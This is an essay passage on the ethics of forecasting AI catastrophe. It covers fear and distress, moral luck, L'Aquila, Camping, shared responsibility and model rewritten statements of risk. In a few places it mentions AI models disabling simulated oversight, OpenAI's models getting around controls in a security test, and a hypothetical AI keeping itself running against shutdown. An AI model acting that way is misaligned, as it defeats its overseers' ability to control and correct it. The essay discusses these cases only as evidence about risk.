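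Fear of nuclear war is perhaps a closer comparison, because most people who felt it had never experienced nuclear war. Around 1980 the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to about 1,100 American school students and reported widespread dread. Critics objected that the sample was unrepresentative and the questions were leading. A regular national survey of high-school seniors, which also covered many other subjects, is more reliable. It found that the share who often worried about nuclear war roughly quadrupled between 1976 and 1982, to nearly a third. During those years campaigners warned more loudly, but the Soviet Union also invaded Afghanistan and relations between the superpowers worsened sharply. The students could have been responding to the warnings, the events or both.

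A Finnish team led by Kari Poikolainen came closer to measuring harm. They questioned teenagers around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and examined them again five years later. Those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to have a common mental disorder, even after adjusting for other risk factors. The fear was recorded before the illness, but it may not have caused it. Teenagers who are prone to anxiety may be more likely both to fear nuclear war and to fall ill later.

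### What would show that a forecast caused distress?

The evidence would have to measure distress, such as lost sleep, panic or an inability to work or plan ahead, and link it to AI catastrophe rather than to unemployment or general anxiety. It would also have to show that these people would have been better off not hearing the forecast. Comparing people who read Coxon's thread with people who didn't would not show this, because anxious people may be more likely to read it. Suppose 20% of adults are already highly anxious, and 60% of them read the thread compared with 30% of everyone else. Then 33% of readers will be highly anxious but only 12.5% of non-readers, even if the thread upset nobody.

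A survey that was already under way on 8 September would avoid most of this problem. People interviewers happened to reach on the 7th should resemble those reached on the 10th, so a jump in symptoms would point to something that happened in between. The jump would not show whether people reacted to Hubinger's number, to the politicians who responded to it, or to a headline that had changed "the next decade" to "by 2030". Following the same people for several months would show whether the fear lasted.

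Experiments can separate these causes by assigning messages at random. Van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty about unemployment figures had no significant effect on mood, but such figures rarely frighten people. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about their feelings towards AI, but those feelings are not a measure of distress such as trouble sleeping. A more useful experiment would give people different versions of one warning, for example with and without the range of expert opinion, along with a dismissal such as LeCun's, and measure their anxiety immediately and again a few weeks later. Researchers could not ethically try to frighten people, but they could test versions of a claim that most participants had already heard.

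That would show which wording frightens people more, but not the effect of hearing the claim for the first time. Television and newspapers repeated Coxon's warning for weeks, so researchers would now find few American adults who had never heard it to use as a comparison group. To measure that first effect, they would need records of the same people's anxiety from before 8 September.

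## Who is responsible for distress caused by a forecast that fails?

Suppose many people lost weeks of sleep over a forecast of human extinction, and the forecast then failed, either because its date passed safely or because the forecaster later concluded that the risk had been much lower. The question of who was responsible could mean who caused the distress, who deserves blame for it, or who owes the people affected some repair. The answers may differ. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump could be cancer causes a week of fear. If the lump is harmless, the doctor deserves no blame but should still phone promptly with the result.

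*The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026) recounts a case in which the same people caused the distress, were to blame for it and had to make amends. As a first-year student, the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill went into a packed university computer room with some friends shortly before final exams and falsely announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work. The facilities director made Cantrill and his friends write letters of apology. Responsibility is harder to judge when a forecast fails but the forecaster was sincere.

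### Does blame depend on how things turn out?

On one view, how much we blame forecasters for distress should depend on what they had reason to believe and how carefully they spoke, not on whether the forecast failed. This follows from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, that we can judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control. Forecasters control how thoroughly they study the evidence and how carefully they describe it, but not whether AI later causes a catastrophe or which of their readers are prone to panic.

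Everyday judgements don't follow this principle. In 1976 the philosopher Bernard Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" for cases in which luck seems to affect how much praise or blame someone deserves. He described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that a bystander won't, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would be shocked if the driver didn't feel it. Nagel's *Moral Luck* describes two drivers who were equally careless in not getting their brakes checked. A child runs in front of only one of them. That driver will blame himself for a death, and the other only for a missed check.

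Public speakers can have this kind of luck too. Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon made much the same complaint when they resigned, but Leike's post had about 6 million views and Coxon's 169 million. If one view in 10,000 led to a sleepless night, Leike's post caused 600 and Coxon's 16,900. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how many things a person is responsible for from how responsible the person is. If the two men were equally careful, Coxon would be responsible for more sleepless nights but no more blameworthy than Leike.

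To test the two views on forecasts, imagine that Nina and Owen both warn that humanity will lose control of its future to AI by 2036. Nina has studied the evidence for months and puts the chance at 10%. She says that this is her own judgement and that many experts disagree. Owen has read a headline and announces that this is certain to happen.

| Case | Blame if only care counts | Blame if outcomes count too |
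|---|---|---|
| Nina, and humanity loses control | None | None, and perhaps credit |
| Nina, and the date passes safely | None | Disputed |
| Owen, and humanity loses control | Some, for carelessness | Less |
| Owen, and the date passes safely | The same amount | More |

The second row is the difficult one. Nagel suggests that people judge negligence roughly by multiplying the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. Nina's fault is zero, so the product is zero however many people she frightened. But Nagel thinks decisions under uncertainty can work differently. If the American Revolution had ended in a bloodbath and worse repression, he writes, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they brought on their compatriots, even though the attempt was noble. If Nina persuaded people to give up careers or plans for children, she might blame herself too.

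The outcome is a worse basis for blaming someone who gives a warning than for blaming a driver. The driver's victim is harmed only if the accident happens, but Nina's listeners lose sleep whether or not the catastrophe comes. The outcome affects only whether their fear could have served a purpose. If governments heed Nina and prevent the disaster, she moves from the first row of the table to the second, and anyone who judges her by the outcome alone will blame her even though her warning worked. Judging by the outcome alone would also give Owen credit for a lucky guess.

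The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the danger. A sceptic who studied the evidence and put the risk at 1% isn't to blame just because the catastrophe happens, but one who called it impossible without looking at the evidence deserves blame even if it never happens.

People may judge by outcomes less than philosophers once assumed. In experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, described in the encyclopedia, participants who compared two stories that differed only in outcome tended to blame both characters equally. Participants who read only one story blamed the character more if the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they assumed the character had been more negligent. In 2036 everybody will have seen only one outcome, so they will be tempted to infer from it that Evan Hubinger or his critics were negligent.

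In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) thinks that equally careless drivers deserve equal blame, but that one who killed a child should feel worse and do more than the others. In her view, he would be right that thousands of other drivers are just as careless, but something would be wrong with him if he treated the death as having little to do with him. His friends should remind him how large a part luck played. Critics reply that if he is right to blame himself more, he must deserve more blame. Wolf answers that no exact amount of guilt fits a given fault, so the harm he caused can reasonably affect how bad he feels.

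### The charge of spreading fear

Cantrill published his confession five days after Coxon's thread because he had never seen technologists spread fear so irresponsibly. Nobody can understand every technology, he argues, so the public has to trust experts. When experts frighten people, the fear spreads more easily than any evidence that follows it, and the number of frightened experts starts to look like evidence. Experts should therefore be most careful when they raise an alarm, and they should have to provide the evidence. Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without elaborating, and he is not an expert on either.

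The prank story supports this charge less well than Cantrill suggests. He and his friends knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger was reporting what he believed. The remaining charge is negligence, which is still serious because Hubinger's post offered almost no evidence for a frightening claim. But Cantrill is careless too in attributing the figure of more than 10% to Coxon, who gave no number. He also tells parents that the figure would mean a newborn has a greater than 10% chance of dying because of AI before middle school. His arithmetic is right, but that image may well frighten more parents than Hubinger's words did.

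In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI, objects mainly to the number. He thinks journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. He calls publishing such a figure without evidence "wildly irresponsible", but accepts that researchers should warn people and explain how things could go wrong. Hubinger did write "I personally think", though many readers probably paid more attention to his job title. Leaving out the number would not necessarily have spared anyone distress, because in the experiments on climate reports, people took even "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%.

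*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Lorenz wanted proof of specific negligence so that someone could correct it, and expected Coxon's generalities to produce anxiety and "terrible policy". While Gold wants warners to drop a detail they can't support, Lorenz wants them to add details they ought to have. Coxon could have satisfied both by describing what he had seen at the two companies, although confidentiality agreements may limit what former employees can reveal.

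### The reply that silence also harms

The trust Cantrill describes can also be a reason to speak. If the public relies on experts to notice dangers, an expert who sees one and says nothing lets the public down too. Forlini wanted more detail from Coxon but disagreed with critics who thought he had done more harm than good. Her reason was that the public needs to hear from credible insiders. She also suggested that a warning with few details might make it easier for colleagues to come forward, since they would feel less pressure to prove everything.

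Silence can also make a person responsible for what follows. Under the usual test, set out in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), people are responsible for an outcome if their actions *or omissions* helped to cause it and they weren't acting in ignorance or under compulsion. An engineer who suspects a fault in a bridge and keeps quiet to avoid a panic will share responsibility if it collapses. A commenter quoted in *Defeatism as disempowerment* says that nobody makes a new technology safe "by ignoring its possible dangers". The essay accepts that point but says it illustrates a pitfall of appeals to fear.

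Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, blames AI companies for the public's "dread and fear". He argues that if they focused on useful products and followed ordinary safety rules, people could enjoy the technology without being frightened. So even a critic who rejects the forecast can hold the employer more responsible for the distress than the employee who voiced it.

These replies justify telling the public what one believes and why, but not making the danger sound more certain to get attention. The duty of candour also applies to insiders who think their colleagues are exaggerating. If they keep quiet to avoid an argument at work, they leave people frightened for no good reason.

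### Foreseeable harm and young listeners

Hubinger presumably didn't want anyone to lose sleep, but he could have guessed that some people would. Many philosophers think harm that someone foresees but doesn't intend is easier to justify than intended harm, provided that the benefit is large enough and the person tries to limit the damage. The doctor foresees the patient's fear but would be glad if the patient came back for the scan without it. A campaigner who wants people to panic so that they will phone their senators intends the fear, and needs a much stronger justification.

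Speakers can't excuse themselves by saying they never expected a particular reader to panic. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a drilling crew's mistake without foreseeing exactly which safety rule the crew would break, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Similarly, an AI researcher can't know which newspaper will change a date, but after September 2026 any researcher who posts a probability of extinction should expect that some will.

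Speakers have reason to take more care when their audience includes children and teenagers. A ten-year-old may not understand that a 10% chance of dying leaves a 90% chance of surviving, and can't respond to the forecast by voting or changing jobs. Older teenagers make decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to train for a profession, and a forecast with the wrong date can mislead them.

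Speakers should take more care the more young people they can expect to reach. Not every public statement has to be suitable for a child, or nobody could discuss war or cancer on television. Someone who talks to a school or makes videos for teenagers should explain the odds, describe the disagreement among experts and leave time for questions. Someone who writes for other researchers on a social network has a weaker duty, but can still avoid gratuitously vivid descriptions of children dying. Sceptics still shouldn't promise children that everything will be fine, but parents can honestly say that experts disagree, that many think the danger is small, and that capable people are working on it.

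### L'Aquila

People often cite an Italian court case as a warning to scientists who make forecasts. By March 2009, people in L'Aquila, in central Italy, had felt small tremors for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician who measured radon gas, had alarmed the region by predicting larger earthquakes, including one near the town of Sulmona that never came. To calm people down, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, arranged for the Major Risks Commission, a group of government advisers, to meet in L'Aquila on 31 March. He privately called the meeting a "media operation".

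Just before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that according to scientists there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the reporter's suggestion that people should relax with a glass of wine. His explanation was wrong because each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy. It would take about 2,000 tremors of magnitude 4.1, the strongest felt by then, to release as much energy as a single earthquake of magnitude 6.3.

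An earthquake of that size struck in the early hours of 6 April. It killed 309 people and displaced 65,000, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014). Many local families customarily spent the night outdoors after a tremor. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports that prosecutors argued De Bernardinis had persuaded residents to sleep indoors.

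Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientific experts with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, according to Eos. The Independent's *Italian scientists win appeal against manslaughter charge* quotes the accusation that they gave "inexact, incomplete and contradictory information". In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. IFLScience puts the damages they had to pay at $10 million.

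Billi held that the scientists had failed in their legal duties by producing a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk (ZME Science, 2015). He rejected the view, held by many people abroad, that Italy had convicted them for failing to predict an earthquake. Physics World reports that in his 943 pages of reasons he also criticised their "conscious and uncritical" participation in the media operation of Bertolaso, who was not one of the seven defendants.

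On 10 November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that people outside the courtroom shouted "shame" and complained that the Italian state had acquitted itself. On 20 November 2015 Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). The experts had said that the tremors left the chance of a major earthquake unchanged, and De Bernardinis had told the public that there was no danger.

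De Bernardinis's claim was unjustified when he made it on 31 March, before anyone knew what would happen, because he described a low risk as no risk and defended this with bad physics. Sceptics make the same kind of mistake when they move from "the evidence for AI catastrophe is weak" to "it is not coming". But luck still decided whether De Bernardinis went on trial. If no earthquake had come, he would have been just as careless, but he would not have been prosecuted.

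The experts' responsibility is harder to judge. Physics Today's *Italian court clears seismologists of manslaughter charges* (2014) reports that they blamed miscommunication. The higher courts decided that they had committed no crime, but that doesn't settle whether they should have publicly contradicted De Bernardinis during the six days before the earthquake. If a company spokesman turns an AI researcher's cautious estimate into a promise of safety, the researcher could avoid that question by correcting the spokesman immediately.

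L'Aquila also shows what can happen when officials treat distress as the only harm to prevent. Giuliani's failed predictions had frightened people, and officials responded with a reassurance that may have led to deaths. People in L'Aquila could easily protect themselves by sleeping outside, but individuals have no such precaution against an AI catastrophe, so wrongly reassuring them is less likely to put them in danger. Wrongly reassuring a government could do far more harm by discouraging it from demanding safety tests or delaying a project.

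### Harold Camping's apology

The broadcaster Harold Camping did the opposite of De Bernardinis and told people that disaster was certain. Some listeners who believed his date of 21 May 2011 gave up jobs or spent their savings. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 on advertisements that repeated the warning. When nothing happened, Camping said he wasn't responsible for what his followers had done, because he had only taught the Bible.

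Camping's adult followers had made their own decisions, though their children hadn't. But he had told them there was no possibility of error, so he couldn't fairly blame them for keeping nothing in reserve. He had also suggested in a book that the world might end in September 1994, and he should have learned from that when it didn't. He was probably sincere, but he was careless long before his forecast failed.

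In March 2012 Camping published a letter admitting that the prediction had been wrong and sinful, that his critics had been right to say that nobody can know the date, and that he wouldn't look for another. The admission was better than most, but it came ten months late and after a second failed date. Camping asked God for forgiveness but didn't offer to repay his followers, and he took comfort in the number of people who had started talking about the Bible. Philip Tetlock heard the same excuse from political experts who said they had made the right mistake.

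Camping and De Bernardinis both claimed a certainty that nobody could have had. A court convicted only De Bernardinis, partly because prosecutors could connect his words to deaths. The different legal outcomes don't show that false alarms are harmless.

### Who shares the responsibility?

Few people heard Hubinger's forecast directly from him. It may have reached a frightened parent through an editor, a recommendation algorithm and a relative with a large following. Thompson (1980) called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible. He was writing about governments, where officials at least share an employer, whereas the people who pass on a forecast often have only the forecast in common.

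| Who | What they control | What would deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | The estimate and its wording | Claiming more certainty than the evidence allows |
| Employer | The work that the forecast is about, and what staff may say | Taking risks that it believes are unacceptable, or silencing staff |
| Journalist | The headline and the context | Changing the number, date or condition |
| Platform | Which posts people see | Promoting frightening posts for attention despite knowing the harm |
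| Sharer | Whether to pass the claim on, and in what words | Repeating a claim without reading it |

The people who pass on warnings also pass on reassurances. An editor who drops a condition from a reassuring headline, as Reason's editor did, is as much at fault as one who adds a date to a warning.

Everyone who contributed to the distress can offer the excuse that someone else would have done the same anyway. Thompson points out that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everybody, and then nobody is responsible. He would count an action as a cause if, had nobody else done enough to bring about the outcome, that action would have been needed. So a newspaper can't excuse a wrong headline by saying that its rivals printed it too.

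Thompson also recommends describing the outcome as precisely as possible. "Public fear of AI" has too many causes for anyone to disentangle. But if a student left university because she read that there was a 10% chance of extinction *by 2030*, whoever changed Hubinger's ten-year period into that date bears much of the responsibility. If she left because of the original post, Hubinger is more responsible, though he didn't advise anyone to leave university. A careless headline doesn't reduce a forecaster's responsibility for a careless forecast, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that these people divide among themselves.

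A sharer's contribution is small but not negligible. If 100,000 people had shared Coxon's first post and all its views had come from them, each would have brought it about 1,700 views on average. The singer Sheryl Crow, who urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, probably reached many more people. People with large audiences therefore have duties closer to a journalist's than to those of someone who forwards a message to a friend.

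Employers and platforms are hardest to hold responsible, because the people who could have changed a policy are often not the ones who knew about the harm. Thompson proposes deciding in advance who must look for faults in an organisation and recommend changes. That person or group needs to know the organisation well without depending on it too much, and those requirements can conflict. A platform could make an independent team responsible for studying how it spreads frightening claims, and a newspaper could assign an editor to correct reports of forecasts. If the same mistakes continued, people would know whom to ask about them.

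Investigators also have to be willing to name individuals. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to do so. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility. A media inquiry that concluded only that "everyone got carried away" would have the same weakness.

### What would repair consist of?

The facilities director who dealt with Cantrill's prank required two copies of each apology, one for the people the students had wronged and one for him to keep in his drawer in case they did it again. He returned Cantrill's letter when Cantrill graduated four years later. But apologies can't undo everything. Some people in the room still believed in the virus after the students admitted that they had made it up.

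Forecasters who were careless should at least tell the audience that heard the original claim plainly what they got wrong. They should also acknowledge that people suffered and change how they make forecasts. Financial compensation is appropriate only where losses are identifiable and closely connected to the speaker, as with listeners who gave their savings to Camping's campaign. Nobody could calculate what Coxon, Hubinger or a newspaper owed to millions of strangers for a few nights of distress. A company or platform that had behaved badly could instead pay for counselling services or research on the distress.

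It is less clear whether Nina, the careful forecaster, owes anything after the date in her forecast passes safely. Under the Control Principle, she has nothing to apologise for. Wolf would expect more from her. Wolf describes an unnamed virtue, the willingness to take responsibility for the effects of one's actions beyond what strict justice requires. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase they broke even if they may not have been at fault. We would be disturbed if they didn't offer, though the same offer from a bystander would puzzle us.

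Nina should not apologise for being wrong, because most disasters with a well-founded 10% chance never happen. If forecasters apologised every time such a disaster didn't happen, the public would learn to treat reasonable estimates as errors, and researchers would learn to keep those estimates to themselves. Nina could instead say she is sorry people were frightened, explain why she still thinks the warning was reasonable, and answer questions from people who changed their plans because of it. If a careful sceptic gave a disaster a 1% chance and it happened, the sceptic should do the same for people who relied on that estimate.

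Listeners have some obligations too. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* considers how to respond without blame to people who harm others through no fault of their own. It draws ideas from restorative justice, which brings together the people involved in a harm. A public conversation between Nina and some of the people she frightened might help both sides more than a demand for her resignation would.

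Nina's one stricter obligation begins before 2036. If new evidence lowers her estimate from 10% to 1%, she should announce the change as prominently as she announced the warning. If she lets the old figure circulate because it helps her cause or reputation, any further distress is partly her fault, even if she was careful at the start.

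## What should an honest public statement about AI catastrophe contain?

Climate scientists had to work out how to speak honestly about uncertain dangers long before most AI researchers did. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) proposes five principles, which the table applies to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

| Principle | What a forecaster of AI catastrophe would do |
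|---|---|
| Honesty | Give the estimate they really hold |
| Precision | Define the outcome and the date, and be no more exact about the probability than the evidence allows |
| Audience relevance | Tell listeners what they need to know for their own decisions |
| Process transparency | Explain how they reached the estimate |
| Specification of uncertainty about conclusions | Say how far out the estimate could be |

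Keohane and his co-authors consider some of these principles important in themselves and others merely useful, so speakers may sometimes trade the useful ones off against each other. Their main example is the IPCC's 2007 sea-level forecast. The sea rises because warm water expands, glaciers melt, and ice sheets melt or slide into the ocean. IPBES's *An example of the importance of communicating uncertainty in a science-policy interface* explains that scientists had no models that could predict the sliding. The IPCC's best-known range, 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, therefore left out any future acceleration in the sliding. The panel said so, but people who saw only the range could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. A sceptic makes a similar mistake by adding up the AI disasters they can imagine in detail and treating the total as the whole risk.

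### Accuracy and effect

In a 1989 Discover magazine interview, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a conflict between two duties. Scientists owe the public the whole truth, including their doubts, but they also want to prevent harm. Preventing harm takes media coverage, which pushes them to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. Schneider said that no formula could resolve this "double ethical bind" and that each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

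Opponents quoted the passage as a confession. In a reply published by the American Physical Society (APS), Schneider complained that they kept quoting only part of it. One version had him recommending "stretching the truth", a phrase that does not appear in the interview. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) argues that he was attacking the sound-bite system, but the first commenter on the Crooked Timber post thought the full passage was as bad as the edited one. The commenter has a point, since "balance" suggests that a scientist may give up some honesty for effect. Schneider's practical advice was better. He recommended short comparisons that convey both urgency and doubt, with longer articles and books for anyone who wants the details. Even speakers who must choose among true statements for lack of space never have to make a false one.

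Desmond, in *The ethics of expert communication*, doubts that transparency rules can settle how much detail experts should give. A full account of the science gives a minister little to act on, while a bare recommendation hides the reasons for it. In Desmond's example, James Hansen told the US Congress in 1988 that the world was warming over the long term and that he was 99% sure the greenhouse effect was the cause. Other climate scientists objected that he had not conveyed the uncertainty in the models, but Hansen thought he had described the research accurately. He later argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that excessive caution is also dangerous, because it may "lock in future disasters". That is a good reason to speak early, but it doesn't show that 99% confidence was justified.

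### Can openness mislead?

The philosopher Stephen John goes much further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denying that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Many people have a false picture of science, in which good researchers follow a fixed method and never argue about how to present a result. If they see how scientists really work, they may conclude that something has gone wrong and reject a well-supported claim. In 2009, for example, hackers released emails in which a climate researcher mentioned a "trick" for presenting temperature data. He meant a clever technique, and later inquiries found no fraud, but many readers thought he had cheated.

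John does propose a limit: scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which roughly means asserting something because it would be useful for people to believe it. He uses the idea in *Science, truth and dictatorship* to explain the Lysenko affair, in which Soviet authorities promoted a false theory of heredity.

Moore (2018) replied that John's position reminded him of a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, but had no evidence for this. Moore points out that experts distrust the public too, though we hear more often about the public's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects the idea that scientists may lie or withhold information to keep the public's trust. Williams-Jones (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Communication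 Strategy*, argues that scientists owe the public transparency whether or not it increases trust. *Lying increases trust in science* accepts much of John's diagnosis, agreeing that openness about bad news lowers trust, but recommends teaching people that science is fallible.

John's argument is strongest where scientists have established a finding that the public might wrongly reject. Nobody has established how likely an AI catastrophe is, so people on either side who hid their doubts would be protecting only an opinion. But John is right that disclosure can backfire without an explanation. A researcher who admits that a 10% estimate is a personal judgement should add that all such estimates are, including the low ones. Otherwise, listeners may think that only this one lacks a solid basis.

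### How sure must a speaker be?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that it also affects earlier stages of research, such as when a pathologist must decide whether a borderline slide of rat liver shows a tumour.

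Inductive risk helps to explain when to give a warning. Suppose that failing to warn of a real catastrophe would be *L* times as bad as a false alarm, and that a warning would prevent the catastrophe. If its probability is *p*, warning is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × 1, or *p* > 1/(1 + *L*)

If a missed catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, one should warn at any probability above 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed catastrophe is 99 times as bad but a warning has only a one in ten chance of working, the threshold is about 9%. Two researchers who both put the risk of human extinction at 2% can therefore disagree about whether to warn the public without either misjudging the evidence. For the same reason, a sceptic needs stronger evidence to tell a government to ignore the danger than to say "I doubt it".

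Suppose a researcher who believes the risk of extinction from AI is 2% tells a minister it is 20%, because extinction would be so terrible. The minister has already allowed for that severity by deciding to act on any risk above 5%. The exaggeration counts the severity twice and leads the minister to adopt a policy that the honest figure would not have justified. A sceptic who believes 6% but says "practically zero" to prevent panic also takes the decision away from the minister, who would have acted on 6%.

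Lane (2024), in *Experts in Politics*, explains why this decision belongs to the public and its representatives. Knowing where the rocks are doesn't give a ship's captain the right to choose the destination. Lane quotes Francis Collins, who led the US National Institutes of Health during the Covid-19 pandemic and later admitted that public health advisers had attached "infinite value" to saving a life and none to the disruption their advice caused.

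Scientists can't avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others, as some philosophers thought they could. Rudner had already pointed out that settling on a probability also requires deciding when the evidence is good enough. AI forecasters face many such decisions, including how long to look for flaws in their own argument. Douglas later argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can't take the place of evidence. A forecaster who worries about missing a catastrophe may therefore spend another month checking a low estimate, but should not raise it because of the worry.

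### The International AI Safety Report

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments commissioned the most ambitious official attempt to describe these risks. The resulting *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. The wording was always likely to be cautious because it had to satisfy people who disagree this much.

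The chapter on loss of control covers situations in which AI systems escape everyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that expert opinion on how likely this is varies "greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention, and some believe it could end in human extinction. According to the chapter, they disagree because they have different expectations about what AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy it.

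The chapter gives no probability or date for a loss of control and does not indicate how many experts hold each view. Yet Bengio and colleagues do include other forecasts based on judgement. For instance, they report that AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. They could have quoted surveys about extinction with similar caveats.

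Leaving the numbers out does have advantages, because newspapers can't quote a frightening percentage out of context and readers have to look at the evidence. Readers learn more about the danger from the chapter's findings than they would from an average of guesses. The chapter reports that models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, but that the systems of the time couldn't operate alone for long enough to cause a loss of control.

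"Some" could mean one expert in twenty or half of them, and a risk that merits attention could be 0.1% or 50%. A minister who would act at 5% can't tell whether most experts put the risk above or below that. And no one can ever show that "varies greatly" was wrong. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues also cite an expert forecast that gave AI even odds of scoring 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. Benjamin Todd recorded a FrontierMath score of 94% by September 2026, so readers can see that the experts expected too little progress. One sentence giving the median estimates of AI researchers, superforecasters and people who work on existential risk would have removed most of the vagueness.

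Bengio was blunter when speaking for himself. "We can't be in total denial about those risks", he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Keeping a personal opinion separate from an official summary is sensible, as long as the audience knows which one it is hearing. The audience also needs to know the date of the evidence. The evidence in the International AI Safety Report ends in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already acknowledged in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report was too slow. Anyone who quotes the Safety Report's reassurance about "current" systems should add that this meant the systems of 2025.

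### Rewriting a warning

In *When the Experts Are Uncertain* (2013), Lane argues that citizens have to judge some of what experts claim for themselves, as well as checking the experts' credentials. They can't do that with a slogan. An invented safety researcher who wanted to say "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" could offer this headline and statement instead:

> **AI researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036; many experts say less**
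>
> I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036. This is my own judgement, and I could defend anything from 3% to 25%. It takes into account what governments might do. I give a 30% chance that someone builds superintelligence by then, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all thinking. If they do, I put the risk of extinction at 30%, and otherwise at 1%. Companies are trying to build it, nobody has shown they could control it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the controls in a security test. None of this proves that such an AI would kill us. Asked about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median AI researcher said 5% in 2023, with no deadline specified. People who work on these risks said 25% by 2100. Superforecasters said 0.38% in 2022, for extinction alone by 2100. I would halve my estimate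 if testers could reliably find harmful aims that other researchers had secretly trained into advanced models. I would raise it if testers kept missing such aims in new models.

The figures are consistent, since 30% of 30% is 9% and 70% of 1% is 0.7%, which add up to just under 10%. A reader who expects superintelligence much later can change the first figure and recalculate the total.

### Rewriting a dismissal

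"AI extinction is science fiction" gives no probability, date or reason. An invented sceptic could say this:

> **Computer scientist puts risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%; many experts are more worried**
>
> I put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 0.5%. That is a judgement, and 0.1% or 3% would also be reasonable. I think a permanent loss of human control is more likely, at about 3%. I am 90% confident that people will keep limiting what AI systems can reach, as we do with other dangerous machines. If they do, I put the extinction risk at 0.1%, and if they don't, at 4%. My estimates are low because new technology usually takes decades to spread, and it would be extremely hard to kill people on every remote island. But AI has improved faster than I expected, and nobody can test my argument on a machine smarter than us. Superforecasters gave a similar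 figure in 2022, 0.38%. The median AI researcher in 2023 said 5%, though the question also covered humans permanently losing power and set no date, and people who work on these risks said 25% by 2100. I would go up to 5% if an AI system kept itself running for a month while its developers tried to shut it down. I would go lower if AI helped run power grids for ten years without a serious incident.

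Each statement takes little more than a minute to read aloud. The two slogans sounded like opposite answers to the same question, but they didn't show how far apart the speakers were. The statements show that the speakers really do disagree, because the researcher's figure is twenty times the sceptic's and covers a much shorter period. They also show what each speaker would count as evidence for the other side.

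### What a headline leaves out

A headline has room for the outcome, the date, a number and who gave it, and perhaps a few words on disagreement. It has to leave out the evidence, the full range of expert opinion and what would change the speaker's mind. Leaving these out does little harm if the article includes them, because readers know that a headline hasn't given them the reasons. Omissions do the most harm when readers fill them in without noticing.

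| Missing from the headline | What readers may assume | Size of the error in these examples |
|---|---|---|
| The condition on "30% if someone builds superintelligence" | The overall risk is 30% | 3 times too high |
| That the 10% is one researcher's estimate | AI researchers typically say 10% | Twice their median |
| That the sceptic's 0.5% covers only extinction | The risk of losing control is also 0.5% | 6 times too low |
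| The date on the 10% | It means by 2030 | More than twice too high, if the yearly risk is steady |

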